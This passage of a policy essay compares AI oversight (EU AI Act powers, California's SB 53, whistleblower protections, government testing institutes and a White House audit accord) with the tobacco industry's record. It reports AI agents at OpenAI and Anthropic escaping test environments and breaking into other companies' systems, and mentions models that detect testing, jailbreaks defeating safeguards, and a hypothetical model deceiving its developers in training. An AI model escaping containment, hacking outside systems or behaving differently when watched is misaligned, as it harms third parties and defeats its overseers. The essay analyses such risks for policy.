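The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the source code, the weights and as much access as the company's own employees have. It can require the company to turn off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. The Commission can examine a developer's files as well as its product, whereas government laboratories could test cigarettes but not read the makers' files.

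The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

Fines can reach 3 percent of yearly sales. At Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, the maximum would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The Act uses the previous year's sales, so the actual maximum for a company growing this quickly would be lower, but still large enough to concern its board.

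The time limit on fines is a weakness. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from when the conduct occurs or, if it is continuous, from when it stops. Investigative steps restart this period, up to a total of ten years. Under this rule, a misleading answer sent in 1963 would have been safe from a fine by 1968 if nobody had investigated, 27 years before JAMA published its studies of the leaked tobacco papers. A company that never files a required report is in a worse position, because the Commission could treat the failure as continuing.

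To use these powers, the AI Office also needs people who know what to ask for. It had 140 staff in 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. The office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These reports could help the office identify which documents to demand.

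### The first questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On July 31, two days before its new powers began, the Commission said it was in talks with both companies, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. According to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public.

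By early September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to selected developers, which it did not name. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

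*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

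The value of the formal requests depends on the quality of the replies, which the Commission was still assessing in December.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Such requests are the mildest of the powers the Commission had gained four months earlier.

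### Whether the Act covers testing before release

The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. In October, legal experts doubted that the Act covered the summer's incidents, because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

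The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. The agents broke into real companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their tests contained, so an accidental escape fits the definition badly.

Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument. It requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if everything before release fell outside the Act. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to read the duty as beginning when a model goes on sale but also covering its earlier development. The Commission could then examine the testing of any model that eventually reached the European market, but not of one that the company kept to itself.

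The exemption also protects developers less when they test a model that is already on sale. According to the unsigned article, OpenAI's incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. If Sol was on sale in Europe at the time, the Act might cover it and exempt the unreleased model.

Companies that sign the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the code is a way to show compliance with the Act and cannot extend the Act to activities it exempts. The companies might also object that the July events came before the Commission could fine anyone, although the duties had applied for almost a year. The Commission has published guidelines on how it reads the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A ruling from the court could take years.

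### Following a finding from the laboratory

In the previous section's example, a developer discovers on January 10 that an internal model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The EU rules do not require the developer to report this immediately. Nobody has been harmed, so there is no serious incident, and the company can argue that the Act does not cover unreleased models.

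A signatory to the code should check whether its framework is still adequate, but that assessment stays inside the company. If it already sells an advanced model, its next six-monthly Model Report must give a high-level account of how future models may differ. A careful reader at the AI Office might infer something about an upcoming model from a sentence about improved cybersecurity skills.

The independent evaluators would probably be the first outsiders to learn of the finding, some weeks before release. They must protect the company's confidential information, so they are unlikely to tell the public then. If the model goes on sale on June 1, the AI Office receives the finding that day, 142 days after the discovery, or around June 22 if the Office allows the full delay.

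The public might later get a short summary, if the company considers one necessary. SB 53 would help here by requiring a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment by June 1. Under the EU rules, if the company never releases the model, people outside it may never learn of the finding.

A company could hide the result by leaving it out of the Model Report. This would be riskier than hiding a study of smokers, because some of the evidence is in the product itself. Commission experts with access to the weights could find the same ability through their own tests, if they were skilled enough and thought to look for it. But if the model had deceived its developers during training and later training had removed the behaviour, the experts could learn this only from the company's records or from somebody willing to talk.

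The EU rules cover slowly accumulating harms better than SB 53 does. In the previous section's example, a chatbot seriously harms one in 10,000 of its 100 million users. The code names public mental health among the examples that companies must draw on when they list possible systemic risks, and serious harm to a person's mental health is a reportable incident. The company could reasonably argue that the definition of systemic risk excludes this harm because older and weaker chatbots cause it too. It would still have to report serious incidents, so a finding like the tobacco companies' would have a fair chance of reaching a regulator.

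Neither Article 55 nor the safety chapter forbids a company from playing down a danger in public, so a developer could still send the AI Office an honest report while telling its customers that the chatbot was harmless. Advertising or consumer protection laws might apply, however. In formal proceedings, the Commission can disclose information despite a company's claim of business secrecy if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first give the company at least a week to object.

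## Protection for employees who speak out

Regulators can act on a missing report or a false statement only if they find out about it, and the people most likely to know work for the company, as with DuPont's blood tests. Whistleblower laws encourage these employees to speak up, and lawyers call the reports these laws cover "protected disclosures." Two tobacco scientists, Victor DeNoble and Jeffrey Wigand, had almost no such protection.

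### DeNoble's nicotine study

In 1980, Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, a psychologist who studied how drugs affect animals, to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company hoped to find a nicotine substitute that would affect the brain the same way without straining the heart. DeNoble described the work under oath for the government's racketeering case in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*.

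In the main experiment, rats could press two levers, one that delivered nicotine into a vein and one that did nothing. They kept pressing the nicotine lever. When DeNoble's team then gave some of them a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, those rats stopped. Rats given a drug that blocks its effects only outside the brain continued, so they were evidently pressing the lever for nicotine's effects on the brain.

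The finding was limited. DeNoble called nicotine a "weak reinforcer" in rats, which worked less for it than for cocaine, and said that such a test could not prove addiction by itself. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*, however, reports that the researchers had concluded nicotine was addictive. Despite the finding's limits, experts told the newspaper that the paper would have been the first and best of its kind.

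In January 1983 Philip Morris allowed DeNoble to submit the paper to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it for publication in September. In July his managers told him to withdraw it. He recalled them saying that the work was sensitive and the timing was wrong. They also cancelled his presentation at a scientific meeting. The only study they encouraged him to publish had found that rats behaved normally after they stopped receiving nicotine, which suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence.

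On April 5, 1984, a manager praised the laboratory's work and then told DeNoble to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. The stated reason was that the research contradicted the industry's position in litigation. DeNoble could take a much lesser job, leave with a cash settlement, or stay on the payroll while he looked for work elsewhere. He chose to stay on the payroll while he looked.

DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. In 1985 he asked for permission to publish, and Philip Morris refused. The next year he and his colleague Paul Mele presented some of their results at a conference anyway. A company lawyer wrote that this breached the agreement and that Philip Morris expected him to comply in future. DeNoble testified that his reaction was "Fear". He also submitted research to *Psychopharmacology* again in 1986, but that manuscript was not published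 either, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). He testified to a House subcommittee in April 1994, almost eleven years after he withdrew the original paper.

Federal law protected private employees who reported a danger only under particular statutes, though courts in some states let employees sue over dismissals that violated a clear public policy, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. The employee protections in the Toxic Substances Control Act did not cover tobacco. DeNoble also had no obvious offence to report, since no law required Philip Morris to publish a nicotine study.

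### Wigand's two agreements

Brown & Williamson hired Wigand as its head of research in 1989, at $300,000 a year, to develop a safer cigarette. Wigand (2007), in *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand Before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections*, traced his later dismissal to a dispute about coumarin, a flavouring in the company's pipe tobacco that a draft federal report had classified as a carcinogen. Wigand wanted to remove it, but Thomas Sandefur, the company's president, said that doing so would hurt sales. Wigand put his argument in a memo, and the company fired him in March 1993.

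He negotiated two years of salary and health insurance. That September, Brown & Williamson sued him for telling a colleague about his pay and stopped the salary and insurance. One of his daughters had a serious medical condition. The company offered only to restore these benefits if he signed a second agreement, and he did. The agreement barred him from discussing the company's internal workings unless a company lawyer was present or had approved his words.

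In May 1994 Wigand began secretly teaching officials at the Food and Drug Administration how cigarettes were designed, travelling under assumed names and using unmarked entrances. In August 1995 he recorded an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, but CBS decided not to broadcast it. According to a transcript on McSpotlight, its managers feared a multi-billion-dollar suit for tortious interference, on the grounds that CBS had induced Wigand to break his contract. Wigand's agreement therefore helped to stop CBS from broadcasting the interview, although CBS had never signed it.

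Mississippi, which was suing the industry, then summoned Wigand to testify. The state's supreme court allowed the testimony, but a Kentucky court ordered that he be held in contempt if he gave it. He testified anyway. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained the sealed testimony and published it in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview soon afterwards. Brown & Williamson was already suing him for theft of trade secrets, and it dropped the case in June 1997 only because state attorneys general threatened to walk out of settlement talks with the industry.

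Wigand told Congress that no whistleblower statute had protected him, and that he would probably have come forward around 1990 if he had been sure of protection for his family. He was supporting a whistleblower bill at the time, so he had a reason to stress this. His account is still plausible, because he describes staying in his job three more years to keep his salary and health insurance.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

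In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused would lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, a former member of an OpenAI safety team, told a Senate hearing that employees also had to keep the agreement secret. Brown & Williamson had used similar leverage against Wigand by withholding benefits he had already negotiated.

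OpenAI quickly apologised and promised to remove the terms. Current and former employees published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Their lawyers also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), arguing that the agreements broke its rule against contracts that stop people reporting securities violations.

The apology did not change the law that had made the agreements possible. American courts generally enforce contracts that adults choose to sign. They sometimes refuse when a contract silences a legitimate whistleblower, but employees cannot count on this when deciding whether to speak. Since 2016, federal law has protected people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report a suspected violation of law. LawAI notes that this protection does not help someone who reports a danger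 that breaks no law.

### What SB 53 gives employees

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protected any employee who had reasonable cause to believe that an employer was breaking the law and reported it to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. It did not protect reports of lawful but dangerous conduct. SB 53 fills part of that gap for covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could include most people who work on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. Courts may have to decide how broadly it applies.

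A covered employee may report that a frontier developer has broken the Act, or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial" danger to public health or safety. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this but need not be right. The danger can come from any of the developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold for a frontier model.

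Employees can make such a report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not punish them for this, or use a policy or contract to prevent it. It must tell covered employees about these rights by displaying a notice at work or sending them one at least once a year.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and these reports need only be made in good faith. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Directors who receive these reports would find it hard to claim later that they did not know about a problem.

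Anonymity may not last, though, because the law does not forbid a company from trying to identify who wrote a report, and often only a few people will have seen a particular test result. If the company identified and punished an employee whose concern was honest but not reasonable, that employee could have no claim under SB 53, even if they had used the channel properly.

SB 53 lets covered employees use the attorney general's existing hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California law requires the state to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, though it is less clear what happens afterwards. LawAI is therefore not quite right when it also criticises the lack of any duty to keep reports to the attorney general confidential.

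An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. This rule matters because employers seldom record that they dismissed someone for reporting a danger, and can usually find another explanation.

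The employee can also ask a court to block the punishment while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from speaking, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the Act does not spell out back pay, reinstatement or damages, and still allows companies to send disputes to private arbitration. Employees can combine the Act's remedies with those in other California laws, so the omission may matter less than it appears, but they may have to litigate to find out.

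The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000. Anthropic takes in that much in about five seconds at the revenue rate it reported for the third quarter of 2026. The threat of an employee lawsuit is the more serious deterrent.

### Four people with something to report

Suppose the safety researcher who found on January 10 that an internal model could exploit unknown software flaws wants to tell the state. The developer may not have to tell the state anything until the quarterly summary on April 1. The researcher is covered because they assess the risk of critical safety incidents, so they can go to the attorney general on January 11. If managers then remove the researcher from the project, the managers will have to justify the removal to the higher standard of proof.

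A cyberattack that caused $1 billion in damage and injured nobody would count as a catastrophic risk, but the developer could still argue that it is not a danger to "public health or safety", which the researcher must report to be protected. A court could agree that financial loss is not enough. Attacks on hospitals or power stations would fit these words more easily, so the researcher's report would be stronger if it described them.

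A product engineer who builds the developer's chatbot app is probably not a covered employee. Suppose the engineer has read the internal report on the six expert teams that tried to get help with a biological weapon, and then sees the company falsely announce that no tester got past its safeguards. The announcement breaks SB 53's ban on false statements, so section 1102.5 protects the engineer for reporting it to the attorney general. The engineer would have a similar advantage on the burden of proof.

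If the company had announced nothing and had not yet released the model, it might have broken no law, and the engineer could lose the job for telling the attorney general about the same test. Section 1102.5 covers far more people than SB 53 does, but its protection depends on the company having a legal duty that it could break. SB 53's publication and reporting duties help because they give every employee more potential violations to report.

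The testers who defeated the safeguards might work for an outside contractor. They would have the best evidence that the announcement was false, but neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers contractors, and the developer could end their contract. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but a successful test is not such an incident, and the right to report carries no protection. LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one developer over a long period might persuade a court that they are really employees. A specialist who tests models for several companies would struggle to do so.

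SB 53 would not protect a present-day Wigand, such as the head of research at an AI company, who learned that its chatbot seriously harms one in 10,000 users and told a television reporter. The harm does not come from a single incident, and the press is not among the permitted recipients. The company could sue for breach of confidentiality and threaten the broadcaster as Brown & Williamson threatened CBS. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) states that the law stops companies from using confidentiality agreements to bar employees from speaking publicly, but the law's text protects only reports to the authorities and inside the company.

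The research chief would be better off than Wigand in dealing with officials. If the company had deceived customers about the chatbot's safety, section 1102.5 would protect a report to the attorney general. The company also could not use an agreement like Wigand's second one to insist that its lawyer be present when the chief met with the attorney general's office. Protection for testimony to Congress is less certain, because SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and both Luskin and LawAI doubt that the term includes members of Congress. Section 1102.5 protects testimony at a public body's hearing, but again only about a breach of the law.

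### The September amendments

An earlier version of SB 53 would have protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection, along with much else, in the first week of September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and noted in its analysis that auditors and outside testers had lost protection as a result. Earlier drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

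Some of the bill's supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower coverage concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. Luskin objects that the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, which can be dangerous, as the nuclear tests in Nevada were. An employee worried about a lawful military use of a model would therefore have no protection under the catastrophic-risk provision.

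SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger from a foreseeable risk or any breach of the Act, so the San Francisco Public Press was also wrong to report that it generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that list determines which employees are covered. Rosenberg's objection is also too strong, since an employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof. Still, an employee who depends on the salary may not want to risk a career on how a judge will apply a threshold of 50 deaths.

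Senator Wiener defended the law as a bold step because it covers safety practices that may be legal. The San Francisco Public Press replied that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways had done this for years and protected contractors too. Illinois also protects every employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

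Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, gave a better defence of the narrowing. Gandhi said that protecting too many people would make misuse more likely, and that developers were worried about their trade secrets. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable when a single employee may have access to information worth billions of dollars. But SB 53 already limits reports to officials and people inside the company, who have little reason to pass secrets to a competitor. This weakens the case for excluding a contractor who takes the same information to the attorney general.

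Business groups argued that the new protections were unnecessary because existing law covered AI workers, and that researchers often disagree about what counts as a danger. Section 1102.5 does cover a great deal, and *More on SB 53*, a commentary from Out of Control, calls California's general protections "pretty robust". But those protections would not have helped the safety researcher on January 11, because the company had broken no law.

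The critics are right that the amendments removed protection from people who are likely to find serious problems. But calling the bill "hollowed out" would be an exaggeration, because not every change narrowed it. An earlier draft had set a higher threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

### European and federal protection

The EU's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. It also covers relatives who might face retaliation in their own jobs, which could matter in an industry where couples often work for the same few companies.

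The directive can also protect people who go to the press, but normally only if they first reported the breach to the authorities and received no appropriate response within the time allowed. They may go to the press directly if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent or manifest danger, or that the authorities would probably not act or would expose them to retaliation. Someone in Europe who gave a television interview like Wigand's today would therefore have a real chance of protection.

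The safety researcher might be less protected under the EU directive. It covers breaches of EU law and conduct that defeats the law's purpose, and the AI Act may not apply to a model that the company has not released. The finding of January 10 would be alarming, but there might be no breach to report. California protects fewer people but allows some of them to report a danger before anyone has broken a rule. The directive also works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably do little for an engineer whose employer is in San Francisco.

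In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring them to show a minimum amount of harm. It would also protect those who report security failures that might let someone steal the technology.

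An employee who won a retaliation case under the bill could get reinstatement, back pay and damages. The bill would also override nondisclosure, non-disparagement and arbitration agreements that conflicted with it. It was still a proposal in January 2026, when whistleblower lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government urged Congress to act. New York's new AI law has no employee protections of its own, but the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of dangers that break no law.

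### Whether protection brings people forward

The best-known evidence on who exposes corporate wrongdoing comes from financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding cases the companies revealed themselves, employees exposed 17 percent, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

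In 82 percent of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. The sample is skewed, because an employee whose company quietly fixed the problem would not appear in it, but the figure is still discouraging for anyone thinking of coming forward.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to speak out. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it can keep part of what the government recovers. Such suits are common in health care, where Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Other differences between the industries may also contribute to this gap. For example, false bills may be easier for staff to notice. A later study, *Cash-for-Information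 Whistleblower Programs* (2021) by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, used differences in whistleblowers' financial incentives under the same act to measure their effect. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in settlements, so the extra claims were not merely weak ones.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no award. The SEC pays its whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases, but the same formula would produce little under SB 53. Even 30 percent of the maximum fine for one violation is $300,000, which Wigand earned in a year at Brown & Williamson. Awards also work best when there is money to recover, and a developer that hides a dangerous test result may not have taken money from anyone.

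Employees usually try their own company first. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards had initially raised the problem internally, according to the SEC's 2021 report. That report is cited in *AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. AIWI also cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, in which firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only an association, and well-run companies may attract more reports, but it is still a reason to take SB 53's anonymous channel seriously.

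Many AI workers seem to distrust such channels. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies and found that a large share did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. Some suspected a report would be useless, or even a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI campaigns on this subject and does not say how many people it interviewed, so the findings are only suggestive. Of the six developers it rated, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the dispute over its exit agreements. None had published information on how reports turned out.

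SB 53's yearly notice should make its protections better known, but employees will have little evidence that the protections work. The outcomes of internal reports can stay private, and reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. Those totals will not include complaints made only inside companies, or show how many people lost their jobs after complaining.

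## Testing and auditing by outsiders

Anyone could buy cigarettes and test them without a tobacco company's permission. In 1953, Ernst Wynder and colleagues produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar onto the animals' backs. An unreleased AI model is stored on computers that its developer controls, so outsiders can test it only if the developer lets them. Once a model is on sale, customers can usually question it only through the developer's service, and the developer can close their accounts. If the developer publishes the model's weights, however, anyone can download and examine it.

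Outsiders could test cigarettes freely, but this helped smokers less than one might expect. The US government tested cigarettes for decades, and its results helped mislead the public.

### The smoking-machine tests

In 1967 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, opened a laboratory to measure the tar and nicotine in the smoke of each brand. A machine drew a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. A pad trapped the smoke particles. Chemists weighed them and subtracted the water and nicotine to get the tar. The FTC published the figures, and from the early 1970s the companies printed them in their advertisements.

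Cigarette manufacturers lowered the tar and nicotine readings from smoking machines partly by putting a ring of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted each puff. The machine's holder left the holes open, but smokers often covered them.

Suppose air from the holes makes up 80 percent of a puff. The machine's 35-millilitre puff then contains 7 millilitres of smoke. A smoker who covers half the holes might cut the share of air to 40 percent, and a 50-millilitre puff would then contain 30 millilitres of smoke. If the smoker also puffs twice a minute, compared with the machine's once, the smoker takes in more than eight times as much smoke as the machine records. Real cigarettes are more complicated, but the printed number could fall steeply in this way while the smoker's dose hardly changed.

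The FTC's machine tests accurately measured what the agency set out to measure. In 1967 it said that a machine could not reproduce how any person smokes and that the tar figures were for comparing brands. Smokers naturally took them as the doses they would inhale. The figures were unreliable even for comparing brands, because people smoked low-tar brands more intensely.

In the early 1980s Brown & Williamson advertised its Barclay brand as having 1 milligram of tar. Barclay's filter had air channels that a smoker's lips crushed but the testing machine's holder did not. The FTC had the cigarette and a laboratory, but rival manufacturers with expert knowledge of filters had to raise the problem. The agency then concluded that the true figure was between 3 and 7 milligrams.

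The FTC closed its laboratory in 1987, and the Tobacco Institute's laboratory took over the routine testing. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence and found no convincing sign that decades of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. The FTC withdrew its approval of the method in 2008, 41 years after the tests began.

An AI company that knows which tests a government will run can prepare its model for them, much as cigarette makers designed filters for the FTC's smoking machine. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use. But AI testers can write new tests and keep them private, whereas the FTC published its method and kept it for four decades.

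### Agreements with government institutes

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an institute to test advanced AI. Neither institute had legal power to demand a model, so both relied on agreements with developers. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed its first two on August 29, 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

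The Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

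NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do even where its safeguards would normally make it refuse. Experts from other parts of government can take part, and the testing can happen in classified settings.

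The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), began testing models before release under promises companies made at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The UK government has since signed memoranda with several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI describes itself as a testing body, not a regulator, and leaves release decisions to developers. It keeps some details of its methods confidential so that companies cannot prepare for the tests.

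In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create a process for reviewing powerful models before release. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), participating companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order requires nondisclosure protections for the models and states that it creates no mandatory licensing or permit system.

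Companies that met officials at the White House accepted the resulting framework, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public could not learn which models the framework covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the benchmarking process behind that decision may be classified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. In the 1970s, by contrast, the public could look up how the FTC's cigarette-testing machine worked.

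The known terms of these arrangements are as follows.

| | Access before release | Confidentiality | Who controls publication | Can a developer withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements, August 2024 | Yes, to major new models | Terms not public | Not announced | No announced terms, but not legally binding |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Yes, often without full safeguards | Allows classified testing | Not announced | Not announced |
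| White House framework, 2026 | Up to 30 days | Nondisclosure protections required | Framework itself unpublished | Participation is voluntary |
| UK AISI | Yes, if the developer agrees | Some methods and results kept private | AISI publishes some results; full terms not public | AISI has had no power to compel access |

The gaps in the last two columns matter most. If a developer can stop cooperating without breaking a law, an institute has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Outsiders cannot tell how strong that pressure is, because softening or dropping a report would leave no public trace.

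SB 53 requires large developers to publish how far outsiders took part in their risk assessments, so customers and journalists might still notice if a developer withdrew from government testing and stopped mentioning it. They could notice only at release, and the disclosure would not explain why the testing had stopped. The EU's rules are firmer because its code requires most signatories to arrange outside evaluation before release, and the Commission has the legal power to demand access to a model.

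### What the institutes have published

The American and British institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covered biology, cybersecurity, software development and the model's safeguards. On cybersecurity tasks that the British institute rated at apprentice level, the model succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the best earlier model in the comparison. Both institutes also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and these worked in most cases.

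The following month they reported on OpenAI's o1. It solved 45 percent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, including three in cryptography that none of the other models tested solved. The best of those models solved 35 percent.

These reports count in favour of the agreements, because a company would not choose to advertise that well-known tricks defeat its safeguards. But the institutes published the Claude report four weeks after the model went on sale, and the o1 report about two weeks after. The reports also included no verdict on whether either company should have released its model.

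It is hard to know how representative the two reports are, because CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and the public has seen only some of the results. Many of the unseen results may be unremarkable, and others may contain details that would help an attacker. But readers cannot tell whether results were withheld for those reasons or because a company wanted to avoid bad publicity.

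CAISI has been blunt about a company with which it had no agreement. In September 2025 it reported on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it could download and run on its own machines. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as proof of American superiority, so politics may explain the difference in tone as well as access does. Still, CAISI could test DeepSeek's models and publish its findings without anyone's permission, just as a chemist could with a packet of cigarettes.

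### The White House accord

Testing examines the model, while an audit checks whether the company has the controls it describes and whether they work. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump that promises outside audits. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

Under the main terms reported in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company will put "robust internal controls" in place and hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work. A board committee at each company will evaluate the auditors' reports. Duball adds in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning how well its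 behaviour matches what its developers intend, and keep it from hacking other systems.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a timetable after a meeting with the companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company must form an internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a schedule for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

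The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards they are to check exist. The timetable sets no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive the report two years later and still have kept its commitment.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House did not announce any way to enforce it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the year's hacking incidents. Defenders can point to the text, which says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and to Mark Zuckerberg's remark that the accord is "a start".

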